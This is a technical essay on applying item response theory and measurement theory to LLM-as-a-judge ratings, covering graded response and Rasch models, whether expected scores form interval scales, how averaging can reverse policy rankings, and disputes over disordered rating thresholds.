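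*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) treats summaries as the examinees and gives each rater and each criterion a severity, since high ratings may be harder to get on one criterion than on another. Choi and colleagues study one judge at a time and use slightly different versions of its prompt as the test questions.

In all these arrangements, θ is whatever the ratings have in common. If every judge in a panel overrates confident answers, confident answers will get a high θ.

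The scale of θ also has no natural zero or unit. In the graded response model, adding 5 to every θ and β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. So does doubling every θ and β while halving α. Choi and colleagues fix the zero and the unit by assuming that θ has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One unit is then about one standard deviation of quality in the dataset, and zero is about the average quality, so the same response would get a lower θ in a dataset of better responses.

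In the partial credit model, the log-odds fix the unit, and researchers often fix the origin by making the thresholds average zero.

Even then, equal differences in θ need not be equal differences in quality. Samejima observed that replacing θ with any increasing function of it, and redrawing the curves to match, leaves the model's fit to the ratings unchanged. The ratings alone can show that A is better than B and B better than C, but whether the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C depends on the choice of curves. She suggested that an important outside variable might settle which version of θ to use, if one of them had a straight-line relationship with it.

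### The expected-score curve

Each value of θ gives one set of rating probabilities and therefore one expected score, E. In the graded response model, E equals 1 plus the sum of the probabilities of getting at least a 2, at least a 3, and so on up to K. Each of these probabilities rises with θ, so E does too.

The partial credit model has an especially simple curve. When θ rises slightly, P_k changes at the rate P_k(k − E). Ratings above the current average gain probability and those below it lose some. The slope of the expected score is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by its rating:

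dE/dθ = Σ k(k − E)P_k = Σ k²P_k − E²

The right-hand side is the variance of the rating, which is always positive, so E always rises with θ. But the curve cannot be a straight line, because E must level off near the top and bottom of the scale. The table shows this for thresholds of −2, −1, 1 and 2.

| θ | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p₅ | Expected score | Slope (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
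| 0 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 3.00 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 3.63 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 4.25 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 4.67 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 4.87 | 0.13 |

Going from θ = 0 to θ = 1 raises the expected score by 0.63, but going from 3 to 4 raises it by only 0.20. The curve is symmetrical, so it flattens the same way at the bottom.

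*Dichotomous & Polytomous Category Information* explains that the variance is also the Fisher information, which measures how much one rating reveals about θ. A judge's ratings are least informative about the responses it rates highest and lowest. With 20 sampled ratings, for example, the typical error in θ would be about 0.3 at θ = 0 and 0.6 at θ = 4.

Severity (λ) shifts the whole curve sideways. A judge with λ = 1 gives a response at θ = 1 an expected score of 3.00, the same score a judge with λ = 0 gives a response at θ = 0. The judge with λ = 0 would give the response at θ = 1 an expected score of 3.63. For a response at θ = 4, the stricter judge's expected score is 4.67 and the other judge's is 4.87. Severity therefore lowers the expected score by 0.63 points at θ = 1 but by only 0.20 at θ = 4, so developers could not correct for it by adding a constant to every score.

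With Muraki's slope, dE/dθ is a times the variance of the rating. A large a puts nearly all the probability on one rating at most values of θ, so the curve looks close to a staircase. If a is 5 and the thresholds stay the same, the slope is only 0.07 at θ = 0, where nearly all the probability is on 3, but 1.28 at θ = 1, where 3 and 4 are equally likely. A large a may describe judge models that write out their reasoning before rating, since their distributions are much narrower.

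### Reading latent quality from the whole distribution

A marker normally gives an answer one mark, so a statistician needs many marks to learn much about the marker or the answer. With a judge model, the statistician can also read the probability of every mark the model might have given. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes three kinds of observation, which are the chosen answer, the probabilities of all the options and the probability of the correct option.

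Researchers can estimate more from full rating distributions than from single ratings. Suppose that one judge with known discrimination rates n responses once each on a five-point scale. The graded response model has n latent qualities and four thresholds, or n + 3 unknowns after fixing the origin. There are only n ratings, so the statistician needs more prompts, more judges or further assumptions. The full distributions give four free probabilities per response, so two responses provide eight numbers for five unknowns.

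We can also use the extra numbers to check the model. In the graded response model, the log-odds of a rating of k or higher are α(θ − β_k). Subtracting one response's log-odds from another's removes the threshold β_k and leaves α times the difference in their quality, which should be the same for every k. For the invented responses A and B, the difference in favour of B is 1.69 for a rating of 3 or higher, 1.33 for 4 or higher, and 1.12 for a 5. These differences are not equal, but they have the same sign and similar sizes, so one latent scale might describe both responses fairly well.

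The item response model cannot describe both A and C if the judge used the same thresholds for both. A's log-odds are 3.24 higher than C's for a rating of 2 or higher, which would make A better, but 2.39 lower for a 5, which would make A worse. Both have an expected score of 3.63, so comparing their expected scores would not reveal this contradiction.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Bridge, a three-step method that uses the full distribution to recover a latent score and relate it to human ratings.

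1. Get the judge model's probability for every rating of every response. When the judge gives only a rating, these come from the rating tokens. When it reasons first, Maia Polo and colleagues sample 50 complete answers and count the ratings, because the token probabilities after one piece of reasoning depend on that reasoning.
2. Find one latent score θ_J for each response, and one set of thresholds for the judge, that reproduce these probabilities as closely as possible. The measure of closeness is the sum of the absolute differences between the judge's probabilities and the model's. The method fixes the first threshold at 0.
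3. Use a smaller set of human ratings to estimate how the judge's latent scores relate to human ones, and where the human thresholds are.

The third step assumes that θ_J = b·θ_H + c·x, where θ_H is the latent score behind the human ratings and x contains features, such as length, that might affect the judge differently from people. After estimating b and c, researchers can calculate θ_H for a new response and predict how a person would rate it.

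The model in the second step is a graded response model with the discrimination set to 1, so the latent scores are measured in units of the judge's noise. If a different prompt makes the judge's distributions narrower, the latent scores spread out, even if the judge is no better at telling good responses from bad ones.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judge models on two benchmarks. BigGen Bench has human ratings of 2,780 responses on a five-point scale. They also used 5,000 human choices between two responses from Chatbot Arena. Given 20 to 320 human labels and no features, Bridge predicted the remaining human judgements more accurately than the judges' raw probabilities did, with better calibration and lower cross-entropy, which penalizes giving low probability to what people chose.

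Without features, θ_H is θ_J divided by b, so the responses stay in the same order as long as b is positive. Bridge's gains in that test therefore came from learning how human ratings correspond to the judge's scale, and they don't show that it ranks responses better. A variant that ignores the order of the categories also did well, so the gains are not much evidence that the categories are ordered.

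Very confident judges cause problems for any method of this kind, because log-odds become infinite when a probability reaches 0 or 1. A rating with a true probability of 2% fails to appear in 50 samples more than a third of the time, which makes its estimated probability 0. Maia Polo and colleagues add a small constant, such as 0.01, to every probability and rescale. This keeps the log-odds finite but compresses the extremes. For example, if a judge choosing between two verdicts gives the better one a probability of 99.9% in one case and 99.999% in another, the log-odds are 6.9 and 11.5 before the adjustment, and 4.5 and 4.6 after it.

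Using the whole distribution removes sampling error, but a judge model can still misjudge a particular response the same way every time. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, allow for this when several judges choose between two answers. They model the log-odds of each judge's verdict as the sum of the panel's shared preference (scaled by that judge's discrimination), the judge's own leaning, the effect of prompt changes, and a leftover error. A large leftover error means the judge's confidence does not match what the other judges' verdicts would predict. Ba and colleagues state that the shared preference is a consensus and does not establish which answer is correct.

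### Seven judges and four versions of each prompt

Choi and colleagues used the graded response model to test whether judge models measure anything consistently. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Qwen3, and two Llama 4 models. The judges rated news summaries, dialogue replies, answers to users' requests, and images, on 20 criteria in total. Each judge used its original prompt and three altered versions, with typing errors in five words, three extra line breaks, or synonyms for five words. The graded response model gives each response one θ across all four versions, but gives each version its own discrimination and thresholds. The researchers used the ratings the judges wrote, sampled without randomness, rather than the token probabilities.

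The first phase of the test needs no human ratings and produces two numbers, marginal reliability and prompt consistency. Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated θ that reflects differences between responses rather than uncertainty in the estimates. Choi and colleagues require it to be at least 0.7. Prompt consistency takes the variation in θ among responses with the same rating and measures how much that variation changes across versions of the prompt, as a fraction of its average. It should be at most 0.1.

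No judge met both standards on every criterion. For summaries, reliability was between 0.81 and 0.94 on relevance, fluency and coherence, but four of the seven judges had reliabilities between 0.55 and 0.66 on factual consistency. Reliability was lowest, at 0.34 to 0.53, on whether a dialogue reply was understandable. Larger models often did better. GPT-4o had a reliability of 0.84 on the helpfulness of answers, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o-mini was more reliable on the naturalness of dialogue, at 0.80 compared with 0.57.

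For images, reliability was high (0.80 to 0.96), but prompt consistency ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, so every judge failed on every image criterion. Choi and colleagues conclude that these judges order images reliably once the prompt is fixed. The image scales had 11 points, and a finer scale can raise reliability by itself.

They tested the effect of the scale on three dialogue criteria, with these average reliabilities across the seven judges:

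| Criterion | 3 points | 5 points | 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Coherence | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Engagingness | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Five-point scales were clearly better than three-point scales. Seven points added little, and one judge's reliability on naturalness fell from 0.94 to 0.81. The three-point results may be too low because the printed prompt gives a scale of 1 to 5 for these criteria in its instructions but 1 to 3 in its answer format.

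More detailed definitions of the criteria tended to improve prompt consistency but had little effect on reliability. Asking for written reasoning as well had mixed effects. For naturalness, it improved GPT-4o's prompt consistency from 0.10 to 0.01 (lower is better) but worsened GPT-4o-mini's from 0.21 to 0.47.

High reliability in this test means that a judge gives similar ratings when the prompt has small edits. The graded response model treats the four ratings of a response as independent once θ is known, so if a judge overrates a long answer under all four versions, the agreement among those ratings counts as evidence that the answer is good. Prompt consistency can also miss errors. It would not change if a typing error made a judge rate every response one point higher, because the same responses would still be grouped together.

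The second phase compares the judges with people. For both the judge and people, Choi and colleagues subtract the median θ of the responses with the lowest rating from the median θ of those with the highest. They then divide the judge's difference by the human one. The ratio was above 1 in 136 of 140 combinations of judge and criterion. It was close to 1 for some judges on the coherence and verbosity of answers, between 2.3 and 2.9 for whether dialogue was understandable, and as high as 4.4 for the quality of edited images. They conclude that judge models perceive a wider range of quality than people do.

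A simpler possible explanation is that the raters use the extreme categories at different rates. The ratio depends heavily on these rates because the model gives θ a standard deviation of about 1 whoever does the rating. Two raters who both perceive quality perfectly, and so perceive the same range of it, could still produce a ratio of 2.9. If one puts half of the responses in the lowest category and half in the highest, the distance between the medians is 1.35. If the other puts only 5% in each of those categories, the distance is 3.92.

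A second measure, the Wasserstein distance, compares the distribution of the judge's θ values with the human one. The distances ranged from 0.15 to 0.61. This measure doesn't match the values response by response, so a judge that ranked the responses in the reverse of the human order could get a perfect score of 0.

The judges' median θ for the coherence of summaries rose with each step in the human rating, but for the quality of edited images in one task it levelled off or fell. The correlations between the judges' and people's ratings were between 0.2 and 0.5 for text and close to zero for images. An image judge can therefore be highly reliable while measuring something quite different from what people mean by quality.

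The study also doesn't test whether the thresholds are ordered or whether each criterion has a single latent quality, two of the premises behind expected scores. Its model imposes both, so it would return ordered thresholds and one θ per response whatever the ratings looked like. Choi and colleagues rejected the partial credit model because it gives every prompt the same discrimination. Muraki's version of that model removes this restriction and would have let the thresholds come out in any order.

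### Combining several judges

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) extends the graded response model to panels of judges. It estimates each judge's discrimination and thresholds on each criterion from the ratings alone, without human labels. A judge that rates at random gets a discrimination near zero and so has almost no influence on the result. The latent qualities for different criteria can be correlated, so a summary's coherence rating also provides some evidence about its relevance.

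Ahn tested the method on summaries, dialogue replies and translations, with 100 random panels of five judges. On the full set of 1,600 summaries, its scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.568 with human ratings, compared with 0.543 for the plain average of the judges' ratings. Most of the gain came from giving each judge its own thresholds, which raised the correlation to 0.551, and weighting the judges by discrimination, which raised it to 0.564. For translations, the total gain was only 0.005.

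AGORA assumes that judges make independent errors once θ is known, and Ahn warns that the combined score will contain any bias that all the judges share. AGORA's last step converts θ back into an expected rating by averaging the judges' expected-score curves. This changes the distances between the responses' scores but not their order, so the Spearman correlations would be the same without this step.

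## Whether equal steps in expected score are equal steps in quality

Converting quality θ into an expected score E keeps responses in order but changes the relative distances between them. To be an interval scale, the expected score would have to preserve those distances too, which requires it to be a linear function of quality, E = c + dθ, with d > 0.

A score can always rise with quality even if equal steps in score are not equal steps in quality. The curve with thresholds of −2, −1, 1 and 2 is an example, because it is much steeper near the middle than near the top. This doesn't affect the ranking of single responses, because the order is always right, but it becomes a problem when developers average scores over many responses.

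### How an average can reverse a ranking

Suppose policy A always produces responses with θ = 2, and policy B produces responses with θ = 0 half the time and θ = 4.4 the other half. B has the higher average quality, 2.2 against 2.0. But A's responses all have an expected score of 4.25, while B's have expected scores of 3.00 and 4.91, which average 3.96, 0.29 points lower than A's.

B's better responses are 2.4 units higher in quality than A's and score 0.66 points higher, while its worse ones are 2 units lower in quality and score 1.25 points lower. The judge model ranks the three kinds of response correctly, and collecting more ratings would not change the result. A training procedure that compares average rewards would favour A.

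Whether that is the wrong choice depends on whether θ itself has equal steps. Other scales put the three kinds of response in the same order and still disagree about the policies:

| Scale for quality | Mean for A | Mean for B | Higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 2.00 | 2.20 | B |
| Expected score | 4.25 | 3.96 | A |
| e^θ | 7.39 | 41.23 | B |
| −e^(−θ) | −0.14 | −0.51 | A |

To say which policy is better on average, developers need a reason to treat the steps of one of these scales as equal.

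### Additive conjoint measurement

Anyone with a balance can build up equal steps in weight, because two lumps of clay pressed together weigh the sum of their separate weights. But nobody can join two mediocre summaries into one that is twice as good. Psychological qualities don't combine like weights either, so some theorists concluded that they could have only ordinal scales. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published an alternative, additive conjoint measurement, which finds equal steps from the way two factors trade off against each other.

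With judge models, the two factors could be response quality and judge severity. The table gives invented expected scores for three responses, each rated by the same three judges, which differ only in severity.

| Response | Strict judge | Middle judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.37 | 3.00 | 3.63 |
| Y | 3.00 | 3.63 | 4.25 |
| Z | 3.63 | 4.25 | 4.67 |

The steps in quality from X to Y and from Y to Z must be equal, even though the lenient judge's score rises by 0.62 over the first and 0.42 over the second. Replacing the lenient judge with the middle one lowers Y's score to 3.63, which is what X gets from the lenient judge, so the change of judge exactly offsets the difference in quality between X and Y. The same change lowers Z's score to 4.25, which is what Y gets from the lenient judge, so it also offsets the difference between Y and Z. This argument depends only on which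 scores are equal, so stretching or squeezing the score scale would not affect it.

This works if the table is additive, meaning that some increasing transformation M turns every score into a sum:

M(score) = quality of the response + leniency of the judge

Two conditions help to check this. Single cancellation requires that if one judge scores Y above X, every judge does, and that if one response gets a higher score from the lenient judge than from the strict one, every response does. Double cancellation involves three responses and three judges. In the table, it requires that

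- if X from the middle judge scores at least as high as Y from the strict judge,
- and Y from the lenient judge scores at least as high as Z from the middle judge,
- then X from the lenient judge scores at least as high as Z from the strict judge.

This follows when each score is written as a sum. The first two lines become X + middle ≥ Y + strict and Y + lenient ≥ Z + middle. Adding them and cancelling Y and middle, which appear on both sides, leaves X + lenient ≥ Z + strict.

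The table passes, with 3.63 on both sides of the last comparison. Suppose the strict judge had given Z 3.80 instead. All three judges would still rank Z above Y and Y above X, so single cancellation would hold. Double cancellation would fail, because 3.80 is higher than the 3.63 that X gets from the lenient judge. No rescaling of the scores could then make the table additive, and the trade-offs between quality and severity would not define equal steps.

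### The argument that the Rasch model provides an interval scale

In the many-facet Rasch model, quality and severity are terms in a sum, and the log-odds of neighbouring ratings take the place of M(score). Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, argued for this connection between the Rasch model and conjoint measurement in the simplest case, where answers are either right or wrong. Conjoint measurement doesn't specify M, but the Rasch model uses the log-odds. The original theory of conjoint measurement also didn't allow for chance, which made it hard to apply to noisy data, while the Rasch model gives probabilities that statisticians can test. Perline and colleagues conclude that if the model holds, abilities and item difficulties are on interval scales with a common unit.

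They examined two datasets. One recorded nine yes-or-no facts, such as recent employment, about 490 people on parole. The other came from an intelligence test taken by 1,094 Danish military recruits. They fitted the Rasch model to each dataset and also used a program to find the increasing transformation that made the data most nearly additive. The two methods gave almost the same spacing of people, with correlations of 0.997 for the parole data and 0.990 for the recruits.

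The cancellation tests were less favourable. Under the stricter of two versions of double cancellation, 24% of the testable sets of three rows and three columns failed in the parole data and 11% in the recruit data. Perline and colleagues judge the parole data a poor fit and the recruit data a good one. But they cite a baseline of 0.2% to 2.6% from a study of other data, and the recruit failure rate is more than four times the top of that range. Some of these failures probably reflect sampling error, since a few groups contained as few as ten recruits.

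The parole data also show that overall fit can be good even when individual items violate the model's assumptions. The Rasch model's overall fit statistic was 0.91, where 1 is expected and only higher values signal a poor fit, but a more specific test found that six of the nine items did not keep a stable difficulty across groups. The near-perfect correlation between the two methods did not reveal this either, because both assume an additive structure and fit the best one.

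Judge models would be easier to test than people. Perline and colleagues point out that nobody can ask a person the same question many times and get independent answers, so they grouped people by total score and used the proportion in each group who got an item right. Developers can read a judge model's rating probabilities for each response, so they can check the cancellation conditions on a table of expected scores from several judges or prompts. Failing either condition would rule out additivity, but some tables that are not additive satisfy both.

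### Why a good fit may not be enough

Researchers still rely on the Rasch argument. *DRIVE-T* (2025), which presents a method for building tests of how well people read charts, describes Rasch measures as interval measures because they are in log-odds. But *Measurement Theory*, a chapter of an online book on psychometrics, cites the psychologist Joel Michell and other critics for the view that standard psychometric practice may not show that psychological attributes are quantities. Fitting a Rasch model assumes that θ is a number on a continuous line. A good fit shows that this assumption is compatible with the ratings, but an attribute that only has an order might have produced similar ratings.

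In the partial credit model, the distance between two responses is inferred from differences in how inconsistently the judge rates them. If a judge had no noise and always gave a 4 to responses with θ between 1 and 2, responses at 1.1 and 1.9 would both get a 4, and the ratings would not show how far apart they are. A judge that follows the partial credit model gives the first response a 4 slightly more often than a 3, and gives the second a 4 about two and a half times as often as a 3.

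Equal steps in θ are therefore equal steps in quality only if the judge's noise, measured in units of quality, is the same size everywhere on the scale. This may not hold, because a judge model might detect small differences between bad answers to a simple question more reliably than large differences between excellent essays.

A further objection applies even if the model fits perfectly: as Samejima observed, any increasing function of θ would fit just as well. In the partial credit model, for instance, the ratio of two neighbouring probabilities is e^(θ − τ), which is also e^θ divided by e^τ. If q = e^θ is the quality and t = e^τ the threshold, the same model becomes

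P_k / P_{k−1} = q / t_k

Responses at θ = 0, 1 and 2 are equally spaced on the θ scale. On the exp(θ) scale they are at 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the second step is 2.7 times as large as the first. Luce and Narens (1983) describe the same choice in physics, where such structures are conventionally represented by multiplication. Taking logarithms gives an additive version that they call equally satisfactory. Conjoint measurement produces an interval scale once someone has decided to treat quality and severity as adding, but the ratings don't determine that choice.

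A defender of θ can reply that addition is the simplest rule and that physicists accept conventions of this kind. This reply is reasonable if the resulting scale is useful for other purposes, such as predicting how much time a response saves its reader. It would also help if different raters arrived at the same spacing.

*Rating the Raters* built one scale of hatefulness from the ratings of nine language models and compared it with a scale built from human ratings. The two scales put comments in a similar order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.916. They also spaced the milder survey questions, on respect, attack and insult, similarly, but the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the language models' scale. A difference in units can't explain this, because it would have stretched both ends equally. Language models may need a more hateful comment than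 humans do before they answer yes to the severe questions. In that case, the questions work differently for the two groups, and distances at that end of the scale are not comparable.

### The same dispute over survey scales

Economists have had a similar argument about life-satisfaction surveys, which *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) recounts. In 2019 Bond and Lang showed that some increasing transformation of the scale could reverse virtually any finding from these surveys, including which of two groups is happier on average. Medians are an exception, because an increasing transformation doesn't change which value is in the middle. Policy B's median would be higher than A's on every scale in the earlier table if B produced its better responses 51% of the time, and lower on every scale if it produced them 49% of the time. The median avoids the spacing problem by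 ignoring how much better or worse the other responses are.

Kaiser and Lepinteur asked how uneven the spacing would have to be to reverse real findings. They measure unevenness from the gaps between neighbouring categories:

C = standard deviation of the gaps / largest possible standard deviation of the gaps

C is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap covers the whole scale. A five-point scale whose top gap is twice as large as each of the others has a C of 0.20.

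In a survey to find realistic values of C, 1,127 people in the United States and Britain rated their satisfaction from 0 to 10, then placed the 11 ratings on a line to show how far apart they had meant them to be. Among those who passed the comprehension checks, the average C was 0.17 after corrections for lack of effort. About 36% said they had intended equal spacing. Comparing people's ratings of their own height with their real heights gave a C of 0.14.

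In a reanalysis of 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers, some increasing relabelling of the categories could reverse the sign of about 60% of the estimates, but only 25% could be reversed with a C of up to 0.20. Almost none of the estimates that the papers discussed and that were statistically significant at the 5% level could be reversed within that limit.

Effect sizes were much less robust. In American data, equal spacing implied that an unemployed person would need about $226,000 more income a year to be as satisfied as someone with a job. With a C of 0.20, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. Mildly uneven spacing therefore does not change most well-supported rankings, but it makes ratios of differences unreliable.

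These results describe human respondents, and a judge model may space its categories differently. Developers could adapt the method based on height by asking a judge to rate texts on a property whose amount is known, such as the number of factual errors. They would then have to assume that the judge spaces its ratings of overall quality in the same way.

C does not account for differences in θ within a category. Relabelling the five categories can put policy B's average rating above policy A's only if C is at least 0.41, about twice the human figure. By this standard A's lead looks safe, but B has the higher mean θ. A's 5s all have θ = 2 and nearly all of B's have θ = 4.4, yet any relabelling gives every 5 the same value. Bond and Lang also raised this concern about differences within categories. Kaiser and Lepinteur consider it minor for life satisfaction, because whole-number and continuous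 ratings led to nearly the same estimates. It could matter more for a judge model that gives its top rating to a wide range of good responses.

### When treating ratings as numbers is reasonable

*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026), a review of 94 papers on human-computer interaction, shows that researchers commonly treat ordinal data as numbers. The papers contained 257 tests of ordinal data that compared several groups or factors. Of these, 71 were forms of analysis of variance, which compares means, and another 60 used a rank-based method that first averages the raw ratings. Syiem and Velloso warn that treating ordinal data as numbers can produce false positives, hide real effects and even reverse the order of two groups' means. They recommend cumulative link models, which are closely related to the graded response model and estimate the thresholds instead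 of assuming equal steps.

They also report that methods based on means detect effects that rank-based tests miss, and that some statisticians consider these methods robust enough for scales that add up many related questions. There is much less support for using them on a single question, which is what a judge model usually answers.

Combining several ratings reduces the compression because their expected-score curves flatten in different places. For one judge with the thresholds used here, the curve is only 20% as steep at θ = 4 as at θ = 0. For the average of three judges with severities of −2, 0 and 2, it is 40% as steep, so the combined score is still somewhat compressed at the top.

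An expected score from one judge can also be nearly linear over part of its range. Between θ = −2 and θ = 2, the curve in the example stays within 0.02 points of a straight line. If all of two policies' responses are in that range and their average scores differ by more than 0.04, the policy with the higher average score also has the higher mean θ. The reversal depended on responses at θ = 4.4, where the curve is almost flat. Judge models tend to rate most responses highly, so developers can't assume that their responses are in the straight part. The width of that part also depends on the thresholds, which developers would have to estimate.

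Some comparisons hold however the categories are spaced, so they don't require checking the spacing. This is true when, for every rating, one policy is at least as likely as another to receive that rating or higher. Developers who only want to predict the average rating that humans would give don't need equal steps of quality either, because they are predicting the ratings themselves.

### What ordinal judge scores leave undetermined

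*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows that comparing judges with an outside reference, or anchor, such as a set of human scores, can fail to establish the spacing between scores if the anchor is ordinal too. In Sunkavalli's model, each judge's score is the sum of the response's quality, an error shared by all judges, and the judge's own error. An anchor's score also contains quality and its own error, and it may contain some of the judges' shared error, for instance if human raters and judge models both overrate confident answers. The anchor's contamination is the correlation between its total error and the shared error.

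With continuous scores, two judges and two anchors are generally enough to calculate the contamination. The calculation uses covariances, which depend on each variable's units. Ordinal ratings don't provide those units, because doubling both a judge's impressions and cut points would leave the ratings unchanged. The data therefore determine how strongly the impressions correlate but not how much each one varies.

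Sunkavalli gives two sets of parameter values that predict exactly the same correlations, one with a contamination of 0.30 and the other with 0.80. More ordinal anchors don't help, because each adds another unknown scale. Knowing that one anchor is clean doesn't reveal the contamination of another.

Statisticians can still estimate where responses fall along θ after choosing an origin and a unit, as Choi and colleagues did. But ordinal scores alone do not show how much of the variation the judges share is quality and how much is error.

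Three or more continuous anchors solve this problem in principle, because their variances are observable and set the model's units. In a simulation with six judges on a five-point scale, three continuous anchors and 4,000 items, the average estimates of contamination were 0.28, 0.67 and 0.48, compared with true values of 0.30, 0.70 and 0.50. The standard deviations of the estimates were 0.08 to 0.13. Treating the judges' ratings as continuous numbers gave erratic results that depended on how many categories the scale had.

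The model assumes that a given difference in quality changes every judge's score by the same amount, but real judges did not satisfy this assumption. Sunkavalli had six language models from different providers score 499 answers to mathematics and science questions, about half of them wrong. The effect of correctness on the score ranged from 0.32 for one judge to 0.87 for another, and a preliminary test correctly rejected the panel. When Sunkavalli applied the continuous-score method anyway, it estimated contaminations of 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03 for artificial anchors whose true values were 0, 0.4 and 0.7. The last estimate is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. A panel of three people who rated short stories also failed the preliminary test.

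Continuous anchors also add the assumption that each extra point on the anchor stands for the same amount of quality, because in the model an anchor's score is quality plus error. A human mark out of 100 is finer than a rating out of 5, but its steps may be just as uneven. A physical quantity, such as the number of minutes a response saves its reader, has equal units, but the tenth minute saved may matter less than the first. An expected score such as 3.63 has decimals but would still not qualify as a continuous anchor, because its relationship to quality is nonlinear.

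## Whether the rating categories work in the intended order

Unequal spacing distorts the distances between expected scores, but ratings in the wrong order could also make the ranking of responses wrong. If responses rated 3 were better on average than those rated 4, moving probability from 3 to 4 would raise the expected score but indicate a worse response. The best-known way for developers to test for this is to check whether the adjacent-category thresholds are in order, though psychometricians have argued for decades about what the result shows.

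### Labels, average quality and thresholds

Developers define a rating scale so that 4 is above 3, but this doesn't guarantee that responses rated 4 are better on average than those rated 3. It also doesn't guarantee that the thresholds are in order, meaning that the quality at which a 4 becomes more likely than a 3 is higher than the quality at which a 3 becomes more likely than a 2.

Linacre (1999), in *Category Disordering vs. Threshold Disordering*, uses records of patients rated on a seven-level scale of independent functioning to show that the thresholds can be in order when the average functioning at each level is not, and vice versa. In the original data, both were in order. Linacre then swapped the numbers of the two lowest levels, as a data entry error might. Average functioning was now higher at level 1 (−1.97) than at level 2 (−2.18), but the thresholds were still in order despite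 the error. In another version, he kept the correct numbers and deleted half of the ratings at level 2. Average functioning still rose at every level, but the thresholds on either side of level 2 changed from −2.22 and −1.70 to −1.49 and −2.33, so they were no longer in order.

Linacre also gives the example of a building where about 100 people work. Someone counts them every ten minutes, recording a 1 for fewer than 100, a 2 for exactly 100 and a 3 for more. A 2 is between a 1 and a 3, but it almost never occurs, so the thresholds would be out of order.

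Cumulative thresholds can't reveal either problem. Any response that gets at least a 3 also gets at least a 2, so the probability of at least a 3 can't exceed the probability of at least a 2, and it reaches 50% at a higher quality. This is true even if someone has swapped the labels. Adjacent-category thresholds can take any order because, as *Rasch-Andrich Thresholds and Rasch-Thurstone Thresholds* explains, each one compares only two categories.

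### A rating that is never the most likely

The table shows how reversing the thresholds affects an expected score on a three-point scale. It uses the partial credit model, first with thresholds of −1 and 1, then with thresholds of 1 and −1.

| θ | p₁, p₂, p₃ with thresholds −1 and 1 | Expected score | p₁, p₂, p₃ with thresholds 1 and −1 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | 2.00 | 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 | 2.00 |
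| 1 | 0.06, 0.47, 0.47 | 2.40 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.79 | 2.68 |
| 2 | 0.01, 0.27, 0.72 | 2.71 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.94 | 2.92 |

At θ = 0, both versions give an expected score of 2. But with reversed thresholds, 2 is never the most likely rating, because it is more likely than 1 only when θ is above 1 and more likely than 3 only when θ is below −1.

A 2 still indicates middling quality when the thresholds are reversed. If a dataset contains equal numbers of responses at θ = −1, 0 and 1, the average θ is −0.52 for responses rated 1, 0 for those rated 2, and 0.52 for those rated 3. The cumulative thresholds are also in order, at −0.18 and 0.18. With the original thresholds they are at −1.11 and 1.11, so on the cumulative scale the reversal only narrows the middle band.

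The expected score still rises with θ in both versions, because its slope equals the variance of the rating regardless of the order of the thresholds. Reversing the thresholds makes the score more sensitive to θ near the middle of the scale and less sensitive further out. Going from θ = 0 to θ = 1 adds 0.68 to the score instead of 0.40, and going from θ = 1 to θ = 2 adds 0.24 instead of 0.30.

### The dispute over reversed thresholds

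David Andrich, who published a rating-scale version of the Rasch model in 1978, holds that reversed thresholds show that the categories are not working as intended, because he thinks the order of the categories should be a hypothesis that the ratings can contradict.

His reasoning is easier to follow from a derivation of the model in *Method of successive dichotomizations* (Bradley and Massof, 2018). Suppose a judge makes two independent comparisons, first for whether a response deserves at least a 2 and then for whether it deserves a 3. The response passes each comparison with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − τ))). It gets a 1 if it fails both, a 2 if it passes only the first, and a 3 if it passes both. A response can't deserve a 3 without deserving at least a 2, so the derivation discards cases that pass only the second comparison and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

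At θ = 0 with thresholds of −1 and 1, the response passes the comparison for a 2 in 73% of cases and the comparison for a 3 in 27%, and the derivation discards 7% of cases. Reversing the thresholds swaps the two pass rates and raises the discarded share to 53%. If the thresholds do describe two such comparisons, a response can earn a 3 from this judge more easily than a 2, which is hard to reconcile with the intended scale.

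Adams, Wu and Wilson (2012), in *The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy*, reject the inference. After examining several derivations of the model, they concluded that the order of the thresholds and the order of the categories are separate matters. If the ratings fit the model, a higher category indicates higher quality whatever order the thresholds are in, because P_k / P_{k−1} = e^(θ − τ_k) rises with θ for any τ_k. According to Adams and colleagues, reversed thresholds reflect how many ratings fall in each category. *Disordered Rasch-Andrich thresholds*, from the manual for the Rasch software Winsteps, gives an example with 1,000 people exactly at the boundary between the lowest category and the middle one. If 500 of them get the lowest rating, 10 the middle one and 490 the highest, the thresholds are about 3.9 and −3.9, even though the data fit the model perfectly.

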